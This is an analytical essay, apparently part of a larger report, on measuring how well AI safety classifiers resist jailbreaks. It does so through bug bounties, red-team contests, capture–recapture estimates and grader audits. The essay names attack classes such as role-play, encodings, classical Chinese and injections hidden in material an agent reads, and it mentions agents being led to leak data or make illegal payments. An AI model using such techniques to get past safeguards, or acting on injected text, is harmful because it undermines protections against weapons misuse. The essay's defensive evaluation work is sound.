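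The attacks seem to have succeeded in large part because an output classifier never reads the question, where a user can give a word a hidden meaning. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this weakness without special training by having their input classifier read the answers as well as the questions. A developer who blamed every successful attack on gaps in the training data might have spent months generating examples when the classifier needed a different design.

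### Serious vulnerabilities in four systems

Anthropic's third programme, also run through HackerOne, tested four systems. Participants had to find a strategy for eight questions, and maximum rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five questions, it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They report a discovery rate, the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because some systems received far more attention than others.

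The last column of the table gives exact 95% intervals based on the counts, assuming vulnerabilities turn up at random and at a constant rate. The lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
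|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

All four intervals overlap. The final system has the lowest rate, but one more vulnerability would have doubled it to 0.0101, above the rates for the exchange classifier and the two-stage system. Those two have almost identical rates, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as a match. But the exchange classifier's campaign found only two vulnerabilities, so its true rate could easily be three times higher or lower.

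We can also ask how surprising the final system's result would be if it were no better than the previous generation. The two campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the final system received 22% of their combined queries. If both systems were equally weak, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of turning up in the final system's campaign, and the chance of finding at most one there would be

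$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 15\%.$$

This is weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence is stronger if we combine the three newer systems, which all read the question and answer together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. If the rates were equal, a difference at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. Anthropic would have needed about eight times as many queries to separate the final system's interval from the previous generation's, assuming people kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate.

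These calculations treat the campaigns as comparable, but Anthropic changed the rules between them. For the two-stage and final systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and the grading rubrics. It also raised the top reward and added a bonus for more detailed answers. These changes should make attackers more effective, so the newer systems may be better than the comparison suggests. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that covered fewer questions, so someone with a strategy for six of the eight, which counts as a serious vulnerability, had less reason to report it.

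Cunningham and colleagues also counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people were using the free access for other purposes. This filter is sensible because harmless queries would make the discovery rate look too low, but it could also exclude an attacker skilled enough to trigger the classifier rarely. The systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little.

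They also report how long people said they needed to find each vulnerability. The average was 33 hours for the two-stage system, and the only vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours. Four attacks on the previous generation got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, but a minimum tends to fall as the number of findings grows. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with an average of 30 hours, the quickest of 13 would take about 2.3 hours on average. A system with one finding therefore has an advantage on this measure even if its flaws are no harder to find.

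### What finding nothing means

Nobody in the bounty found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. To see how much this rules out, suppose people find such attacks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

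By the rule of three, if testers find nothing in $T$ hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three findings per $T$ hours. For 1,736 hours, that limit is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, or roughly a week of full-time work for 15 people. The true rate may be far lower, but the result can't show that.

By the same rule, the results of the first two programmes are consistent. Zero findings in 4,720 hours are compatible with any rate up to one per 1,570 hours, and the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours is well below that limit. If both systems had been equally hard to break and only one universal jailbreak had been found across the two programmes, there would have been a 44% chance of it being found in the demo. If Anthropic had stopped the demo after five days, it would have reported no universal jailbreak there either.

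The rule doesn't fit individual queries well, because it assumes that each one is a separate attempt with the same chance of success. People who attack a classifier send many small variations of one idea, and if the idea is bad, nearly all the variations fail. The 198,000 queries came at about 114 per hour of work, which suggests many quick retries or some automation. Applied to queries, the rule would give an upper limit of one success in 66,000. If participants sent 200 variations of each idea, they tested 990 ideas, and the limit would be one success in 330 ideas.

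Dependence also widens the intervals in the table. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the previous generation were variations on six ideas, the interval for its rate would be roughly 0.007 to 0.041 instead of 0.010 to 0.032. Counting people may be more realistic than counting queries. None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, up to one person in 61 could be capable of finding one under the same conditions. That limit doesn't apply to people unlike the participants, and expert red-teamers outside the later bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

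Attempts also differ greatly in quality. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a FAR.AI press release, describes tests that combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) and 385 of the guided ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks.

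FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and says this puts the cost of finding one above $14,200. If that is what the unsuccessful search cost, the claim is too strong, because by the rule of three the expected cost could be as low as a third of that, or about $4,700. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, and it used only public techniques. UK AISI's testers, who had inside information, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

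### Estimating how many flaws remain

A bounty produces a list of flaws, but the developer also wants to know how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish.

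Suppose two groups attack the same classifier separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The first group found two thirds of the second group's flaws, so we estimate that its 20 are two thirds of the total:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

The two groups together found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. If the groups had only two flaws in common, the estimated total would be 150, and the developer would know that most of the flaws were still undiscovered.

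The method assumes that a flaw found by one group is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second group. This is unlikely to hold if both groups have read the same research and tried the same published techniques. Suppose the classifier has 60 flaws, 20 easy to find with well-known techniques and 40 hard to find. The table shows what the two groups would find.

| Flaws | Number | First group finds | Second group finds | Expected in common |
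|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 80% (16) | 60% (12) | 9.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 10% (4) | 7.5% (3) | 0.3 |
| All | 60 | 20 | 15 | 9.9 |

The groups find 20 and 15 flaws with about 10 in common, as before, and the formula again gives about 30, but the estimate now leaves out half the flaws. Eckhardt and Lee found this effect in separately written programs.

The estimate will instead be too high if one group specialises in long conversations and the other in encodings, because they will find few of the same flaws. For a safety decision, an overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate. A developer could also compare the flaws found with a generator's prompts to those found by human attackers, but the estimate would be too low if both used the same published techniques.

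Another formula needs data from only one bounty. If $f_1$ flaws each had one finder and $f_2$ flaws each had two, at least about $f_1^2 / (2 f_2)$ flaws remain unfound. With ten flaws that had one finder each and five that had two, at least ten are probably still missing. The formula is designed to estimate a minimum, so differences in how hard flaws are to find distort it less.

Both methods depend on recording duplicates. Cunningham and colleagues report how many serious vulnerabilities people found, but not how many people found each one, so nobody outside the company can apply either formula to their results. Someone must also decide whether two attacks use the same flaw. If the developer treats two wordings of the same role-play as separate flaws, the overlap shrinks, which raises the estimate.

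### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run bounties for universal jailbreaks on questions about biological risks since 2025, but its terms differ from Anthropic's in ways that affect what the bounties can show. The first, announced in July 2025, covered ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, 2025). The second covered GPT-5 on almost the same terms (OpenAI, 2025). The third had fewer questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI turned it into a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize (OpenAI, 2026).

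| Model | Applications opened | Questions | Top prize for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

In the first three, participants had to find a single prompt that would get answers to every question in a new chat. From GPT-5 on, the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. These rules exclude attacks spread over several turns, which participants in Anthropic's first bounty used. A bounty that nobody won under these rules would be weak evidence that a system can resist attackers willing to hold a long conversation.

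The 2025 bounties also rewarded less universal methods, with $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten questions using several different prompts. The terms for GPT-5.5 don't list this prize, though OpenAI says it may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

The number of questions also changes the difficulty. If a prompt has a 0.7 probability of getting an answer to each question, independently, it will get answers to all of them 2.8% of the time when there are ten questions and 17% of the time when there are five. A win in the GPT-5.5 programme would therefore mean less than a win in the GPT-5 programme, and a failure to win would mean more.

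*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a public bounty for hijacking an AI agent through text that it reads, exposing OpenAI's proprietary information and getting around account restrictions. A hijacking attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. The program excludes jailbreaks and refers people interested in them to OpenAI's private campaigns, so only people whom OpenAI admits can earn money by getting past its safeguards against biological misuse.

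### What pay does to the search

Skilled attackers weigh a prize against other uses of their time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours for Anthropic's final system, and at that rate a $35,000 reward is worth about $60 an hour. If the real rate is one per 5,000 hours, the reward is worth $7 an hour. A fixed prize therefore attracts less effort as a classifier improves, and a long period without winners may partly mean that good attackers have stopped trying. OpenAI's increase to $50,000 reduces this problem.

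The money also goes to a few people. Gray Swan, a security company, runs Arena, a platform where about 15,000 specialists compete to break AI models. *Forbes' Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in the magazine's Bosnian edition, describes a 23-year-old security engineer who started for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. Many participants in such contests probably care more about enjoyment, learning or reputation than pay, so a contest may attract people who like clever tricks and miss those who would patiently work through a tedious attack.

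Participants also stop improving an attack once it earns the full reward. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer earned the full reward if it was half as detailed as a helpful-only model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks with a better incentive. A later bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail was meant to correct this. Rewarding only the first person to find a flaw also gives later finders little reason to report it, so the developer loses the duplicate reports it would need to estimate how many flaws remain.

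### Vetting and open contests

Vetting can make a small programme much more effective. Only four of the 13,960 people who tried Anthropic's demo passed every level. A random group of 183 participants would have had about a 5% chance of including at least one of those four, compared with about 95% for a random 183 of the 339 who passed at least one question. A good application process tries to narrow the pool in a similar way before anyone has made an attempt.

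Application criteria can exclude useful people. OpenAI invites a list of trusted biology red-teamers and reviews new applicants' affiliations and experience. They can judge whether an answer is dangerous, but the best attacker might be a hobbyist with no affiliation. Using a language model to score applications, as Anthropic did, could also favour people who describe attacks in familiar terms. An open contest avoids this screening, but a company can't safely give everyone questions whose answers would help make a weapon.

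The largest open contest with published figures targeted AI agents instead. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes the competition, which Gray Swan organised and UK AISI hosted in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, in 44 scenarios that included leaking private data and making illegal payments. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, about one in 29, and every model failed in every category.

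By comparison, participants in Anthropic's third programme needed between about 53,000 and 198,000 queries per serious vulnerability. Most of the difference could come from how success was defined, because one broken rule was enough in the contest, while a serious vulnerability required answers to at least six questions. Contests with easier targets also produce more successes, and the 62,000 in this one let researchers compare models and kinds of attack precisely. For example, attacks hidden in material that an agent reads worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

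A developer could copy this advantage by recording partial successes in a bounty for weapons questions. It could publish how many attacks got answers to each number of questions at each level of detail, instead of counting only those that got answers to six of eight. Sharma and colleagues did this for their first bounty, so we know that only four reports got an answer to the hardest question. Such data would help a developer notice an improvement long before the count of serious vulnerabilities was large enough to show it.

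### What secrecy hides

Companies have good reason to keep successful jailbreaks secret. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that worked on the most secure models often worked on other companies' models too, so publishing one could expose systems whose developers had never tested for it. But secrecy also stops those developers from learning about the weakness.

OpenAI's bounty participants sign agreements that cover all their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications. When OpenAI announced its permanent programme, after the earlier rounds had begun or ended, it gave no figures for participants or hours and did not say whether anybody had won a prize. Outsiders therefore can't apply even the rule of three, or tell whether a bounty attracted 20 people for an afternoon or 200 people for a month.

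Such agreements may also discourage researchers who want to publish their work or build a reputation. Anthropic named the winners of its demo, and the security engineers who took part could point to their success. OpenAI's higher prize has to make up for the lack of public credit.

Companies can publish most of what outsiders need without publishing the attacks. Anthropic's short list of successful attack classes, which included no working prompts, was enough for the comparison with the training method above. If Anthropic had also reported how many examples of each class its generator wrote, readers could have distinguished the classes the generator left out from those it covered too narrowly.

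## What stays shared after people have attacked the classifier

A bounty adds attacks that didn't come from a generator, but the developer still chooses the questions, decides what counts as a harmful answer and supplies the grader. The table shows where each part of a test usually comes from.

| Part of the test | Same-generator test | Bounty | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises for the questions | Generator | Participants | Participants |
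| Forbidden subjects | Developer's rules | Developer's rules | Outside experts and customers |
| Standard for a harmful answer | Helpful-only model's answers | Helpful-only model's answers | Expert-written rubrics |
| Grading | Language model | Language model | Experts, at least for a sample |
| Software between classifier and user | Often left out | Production system or a close copy | Production system |

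### Subjects missing from the rules

Expert testers who work from the developer's policy can miss subjects the policy omits, and a bounty has the same weakness. For example, Sharma and colleagues published chemical weapons rules that define most harmful content using a treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. A participant who got dangerous advice from the assistant about a chemical not on those lists would earn nothing.

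A subject that is on the list but poorly covered in training has some chance of coming up. Suppose the rules cover 40 subjects, two of them poorly, and the developer picks eight at random for the bounty. The chance of including at least one weak subject is

$$1 - \frac{32 \times 31}{40 \times 39} \approx 36\%.$$

For a subject missing from the rules, the chance is zero, however many people take part.

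A classifier that detects harmful requests in a new disguise can still miss harmful content on a new subject. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested eight open classifiers on threats that had got past the classifier of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 93.4 out of 100 on requests disguised in classical Chinese, but only 21.2 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. None of the eight scored above 27.1 on that subject. The eight classifiers' developers probably never meant to block such misinformation, and people in different countries would disagree about what counts as misinformation. Bounties based on those developers' rules would not have shown that Sangfor's customers wanted it blocked.

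According to Ming and colleagues, customers report most of the missing subjects. For example, a bank noticed requests for help with gambling. Sangfor also searches its traffic for subjects that nobody has reported. The system converts each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together, and calculates the conversation's average distance from the ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from each other, and groups them. Once a group has 30 conversations, staff check whether it is a new kind of harm.

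This search doesn't depend on the written rules, but it can miss a harmful subject that closely resembles a harmless one in the training data. Waiting for 30 examples may be acceptable for gambling, but it would be far too slow for weapons.

### Graders that attackers can exploit

Anthropic's rubrics list what a helpful-only model wrote in answer to each question. Participants therefore get credit for harmless background that the model included, but none for a dangerous detail it left out.

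This grading helps explain why reworded questions and very long answers scored so well in the first bounty. The answer to a nearly harmless question could still match parts of the rubric, and extra length raises the score. Suppose a rubric has 12 topics and an answer must cover four to pass. If each 100 words of loosely related text has a 5% chance of mentioning any given topic, a 100-word answer covers 0.6 topics on average and a 1,000-word answer covers 4.8.

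Sharma and colleagues therefore think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than a helpful-only model's. This suggests that the scores understate how well the classifiers did. But participants who exploited the grader also spent less time attacking the classifiers, so the bounty is weaker evidence of how the system would resist someone who needed working instructions.

In the public demo, a Claude model compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic later found that this grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. A model with safety training probably refuses most often when an answer looks dangerous, so the missing grades may include some of the most important ones. Participants could usually get a grade by running the grader again. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the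 seventh question but not the eighth.

Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. This measures the grader's consistency, not its accuracy. If the grader mistakes general chemistry for usable instructions, it will probably make the same mistake the second time.

### How often graders and people agree

*GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark for measuring how well jailbreaks work, compared language-model graders with two experts. The experts labelled 700 answers and agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. Their agreement with three language models ranged from 88.5% to 97.1%. One of them, DeepSeek-v3, agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other.

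Agreement is lower on difficult cases. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes checking a Gemini grader on examples where it had rated two similar models differently. The researchers agreed with it on 91% of 80 decisions about whether an answer fulfilled a dangerous request, and on 79% of 104 decisions about whether the model had refused a harmless one. If the second figure is typical, graders may be less reliable at measuring false alarms than at measuring successful attacks.

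Graders also differ in the mistakes they make. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) finds that language-model graders recognise refusals well but overrate answers that promise instructions and give none. One grader gave an average score of 4.66 on a five-point scale to answers that merely repeated the prompt. It also underrated answers that began with a refusal and then complied, a more dangerous mistake because it hides successful attacks. A rubric that looks for specific details should avoid most of these errors, though it is more vulnerable to long answers.

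A grader that is usually right can still give a very inaccurate count of successful attacks when few succeed. Suppose a classifier faces 10,000 attacks and lets through 100 harmful answers and 400 harmless ones. A grader that judges 90% of each kind correctly will count 90 of the harmful answers and 40 of the harmless ones as successes, or 130 in total. If a better classifier lets through only five harmful answers and the same 400 harmless ones, the grader will count about 45 successes. The number of harmful answers fell by a factor of 20, but the grader's count fell by a factor of only about three.

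Experts could correct much of this by checking every reported success, since there would be only 45 to read. They should also check a random sample of the answers the grader passed as harmless, because otherwise they would not find the successes it missed. For weapons, experts need to judge whether the answer would help someone carry out a step. None of these three studies reports a test of that judgment.

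### A flaw outside the classifier

Human attackers can find problems unrelated to the classifier's training, such as the software error in the first bounty that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

A test of the classifier alone would have counted such answers as blocked. Sharma and colleagues' later test of early stopping would also have missed the flaw. They cut each answer off at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and checked whether the text before the cutoff was harmful. They were assuming that the software stops immediately, but the deployed software did not.

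A developer can test for this without harmful material by setting the production system to flag a harmless marker phrase, asking the assistant to write a long text containing it, and counting the words that arrive after the marker.

### Turning a human attack into training data

When people find a new attack, the developer usually wants to train on more than the few examples they submitted. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 1,000 variants of each observed attack strategy. The model first summarised the strategy used in an example, then wrote a prompt in the same style for a different harmful request.

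Of five ways of using generated variants of observed attacks, tested against six published attack strategies, fine-tuning an input classifier worked best. After the system had observed one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions of the strategies, such as a cipher that was not in the training data, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The average success rate over both kinds of test fell from 12% with no generated variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy.

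These results show that one human example can be very valuable, but the generator determines which of the example's features are copied. Suppose an attack works because it combines a fictional story with an unusual answer format. If the generator's summary of the attack includes only the story, it might write 1,000 stories with ordinary answer formats. The classifier would learn to detect the stories, and the next attacker could drop the story and keep the format.

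Peng and colleagues' experiment also has several shared parts:

- A Llama model wrote the variants, a Llama Guard model was the classifier, and another Llama model judged whether attacks had succeeded.
- The same attack programs produced the observed examples and the main test, though with different harmful requests.
- The harmless training queries came from WildChat, and so did the queries that measured false refusals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped the classifier keep its refusal rate low.

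They also assume that the developer can identify successful attacks after they happen. An attack the judge misses would never enter the training data. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

Later systems have tried to automate more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that detects unfamiliar jailbreaks and updates itself on them, usually within a few training steps. When Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, its detector did not flag misinformation about territory or physical safety, because the text looked ordinary, so the classifier was not updated on either subject.

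Sangfor has updated its classifier mainly with Ming and colleagues' system since April 2026. Staff describe a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Three language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and other model calls check them against the description. The system keeps every example the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easier ones. It then trains a new classifier on all the data from this and earlier rounds. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand.

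The team drew its test sets from real traffic after removing the 30 or more starting examples. It also tested the jailbreak classifiers on attacks reproduced from published research. The table shows F1 scores before the first update and after the sixth.

| Jailbreak technique | Sangfor traffic, before | Sangfor traffic, after | Published attack, before | Published attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
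| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 71.5 | 92.4 |

The classifier did almost as well on the published attacks, so what it learned from the model-written variants was not limited to the wording of Sangfor's traffic. This is good evidence that training on variants can work against real attacks. However, the two tests are not entirely independent, because Sangfor's staff also collect new techniques from research papers.

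Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, before staff took over. Ming and colleagues explain that the models writing the examples are weak in such languages. People had found and described the attack, but the generator's weakness still kept the classifier from learning it. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot learn attacks that develop slowly over many turns.

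The rule for releasing an update could let through a classifier that flags too many harmless prompts. A new version needs an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat, with no drop of more than 5 points on earlier ones. Judging from Ming and colleagues' figures, about two thirds of the role-play test is harmful. On such a test, a classifier that caught 99% of attacks and flagged 18% of harmless role-play would still score 95 and pass. The version they trained flagged only 1.7%, but the rule would need a separate limit on false alarms to guarantee a low rate.

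### Why replayed attacks flatter a newer system

Developers can also reuse human attacks as a test. Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the queries from their first bounty against several systems. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and about 14% against a model with safety training. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

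The 16% shows that most of the prompts could not have succeeded against any system. Sharma and colleagues think participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The 0.5% should therefore be compared with the 14%, which gives a reduction of about 96%, rather than taken to mean that the classifiers stopped 99.5% of working attacks.

The improved classifiers did even better on these prompts, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the participants had not targeted those classifiers. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas for attacks. Classifier A misses ten and classifier B misses ten others, so they are equally good. People try every idea once against A, then send each of the ten that worked another 49 times.

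| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas missed | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Prompts in the log | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Prompts that get through | 500 | 10 |
| Success rate | 34% | 0.7% |

B seems 50 times better because the log contains many copies of the ideas that beat A and only one copy of each idea that beats B. If people had attacked B, they would have found its ten weaknesses and exploited those repeatedly instead.

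The advantage is even larger if the developer trained B on the successful attacks from A's bounty. Replay can still check that a new version has not reopened an old weakness, and Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests. But comparing two systems requires a separate group of attackers for each, with similar skill, time and rewards.

### How reuse wears out a held-out set

A set of human attacks also becomes less reliable as a test each time a developer uses it to make a decision. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that analysts who repeatedly choose their next step based on results from held-out data can overfit to that data, even if they never train on it.

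Picking the version with the best test score can inflate that score. Suppose a test contains 50 unrelated attack ideas, and a developer tries 20 versions of a classifier that each catch 90% of such ideas. If the versions' misses are independent, the best version will score about 97% on average. The developer would report a seven-point improvement that came from luck. Real versions usually miss many of the same ideas, which makes the effect smaller.

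Reading the missed attacks does more damage to the test. If the classifier misses five of the 50 ideas and the developer writes training data for those five, the score could rise from 90% to 100% while the classifier still misses almost 10% of new ideas. Making the classifier safer against five attacks is worthwhile, but the developer can no longer use the test to estimate how it handles unfamiliar ones.

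*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites evidence from Kaggle, a company that runs data analysis competitions. Participants repeatedly submit models to be scored on a hidden test set, and at the end the organisers score the best entries on a second, unused set. The two sets of scores often differ enough to show significant overfitting to the first test set.

The same problem may affect Ming and colleagues' results. Two classifiers got an extra round of training because they did not meet the release rule, and the scores used to decide this appear to come from the same test sets as the published results. The role-play score, for instance, rose from 93.5 to 98.4. A rise that large is probably mostly real, but a score is no longer a neutral measurement when the system must reach it before release.

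### Working rules for human attacks

The developer should split the data by attacker or campaign, because one person often sends many variations of the same idea. Suppose each attacker sends 50 prompts and the developer puts a random 10% of all prompts in the test set. The chance that a given attacker has no prompts there is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, so almost everyone appears in both sets. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this overlap by keeping the red-teamers in their test set out of the training data. Two people can still use the same published technique, so splitting by campaign or date is stricter.

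People outside the training team should keep some of the data sealed and return as little information from tests on it as possible. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a method that returns only yes or no. Suppose a developer tests ten versions in turn and uses each answer to decide what to try next. Across all possible sequences of answers, the developer could test at most $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ different versions. If each bad version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing by luck, the chance that any bad version passes is at most about 1%. If the pass mark is 90%, about 300 unrelated attacks are enough to keep a classifier that catches 80% of attacks to that 1 in 100,000 chance.

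If the testers instead returned the exact number of misses out of 1,000, there would be about a million possible versions after only three tests, and the guarantee would be worthless. A developer who gets only a yes or no doesn't know what to fix when a version fails, so they need a separate set of attacks to study. They should move attacks out of the sealed set once anyone on the training team has read them.

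A sealed set protects only against overfitting. If all its attacks came from one bounty, it has the same subjects, grader and kinds of participant as that bounty, and it will become outdated as attackers change their methods. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues describe keeping a sealed set.

After retraining, the developer should run a new campaign, because the old prompts no longer show what people would try against the new version. Cunningham and colleagues ran a separate campaign for each of their four systems and replaced half the questions partway through. They recommend regular human red-teaming because relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting. But language models wrote and applied the rubrics in all four campaigns, and all the questions concerned the same kinds of weapons.

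A company that updates its classifier every few days can't run a bounty for each update. It could release small updates after testing them on fresh traffic and old attacks, and run a new bounty every few months or after any change to the rules or the classifier's design. Between bounties, the latest result applies to an older version, so the company should publish it with the version number and date.
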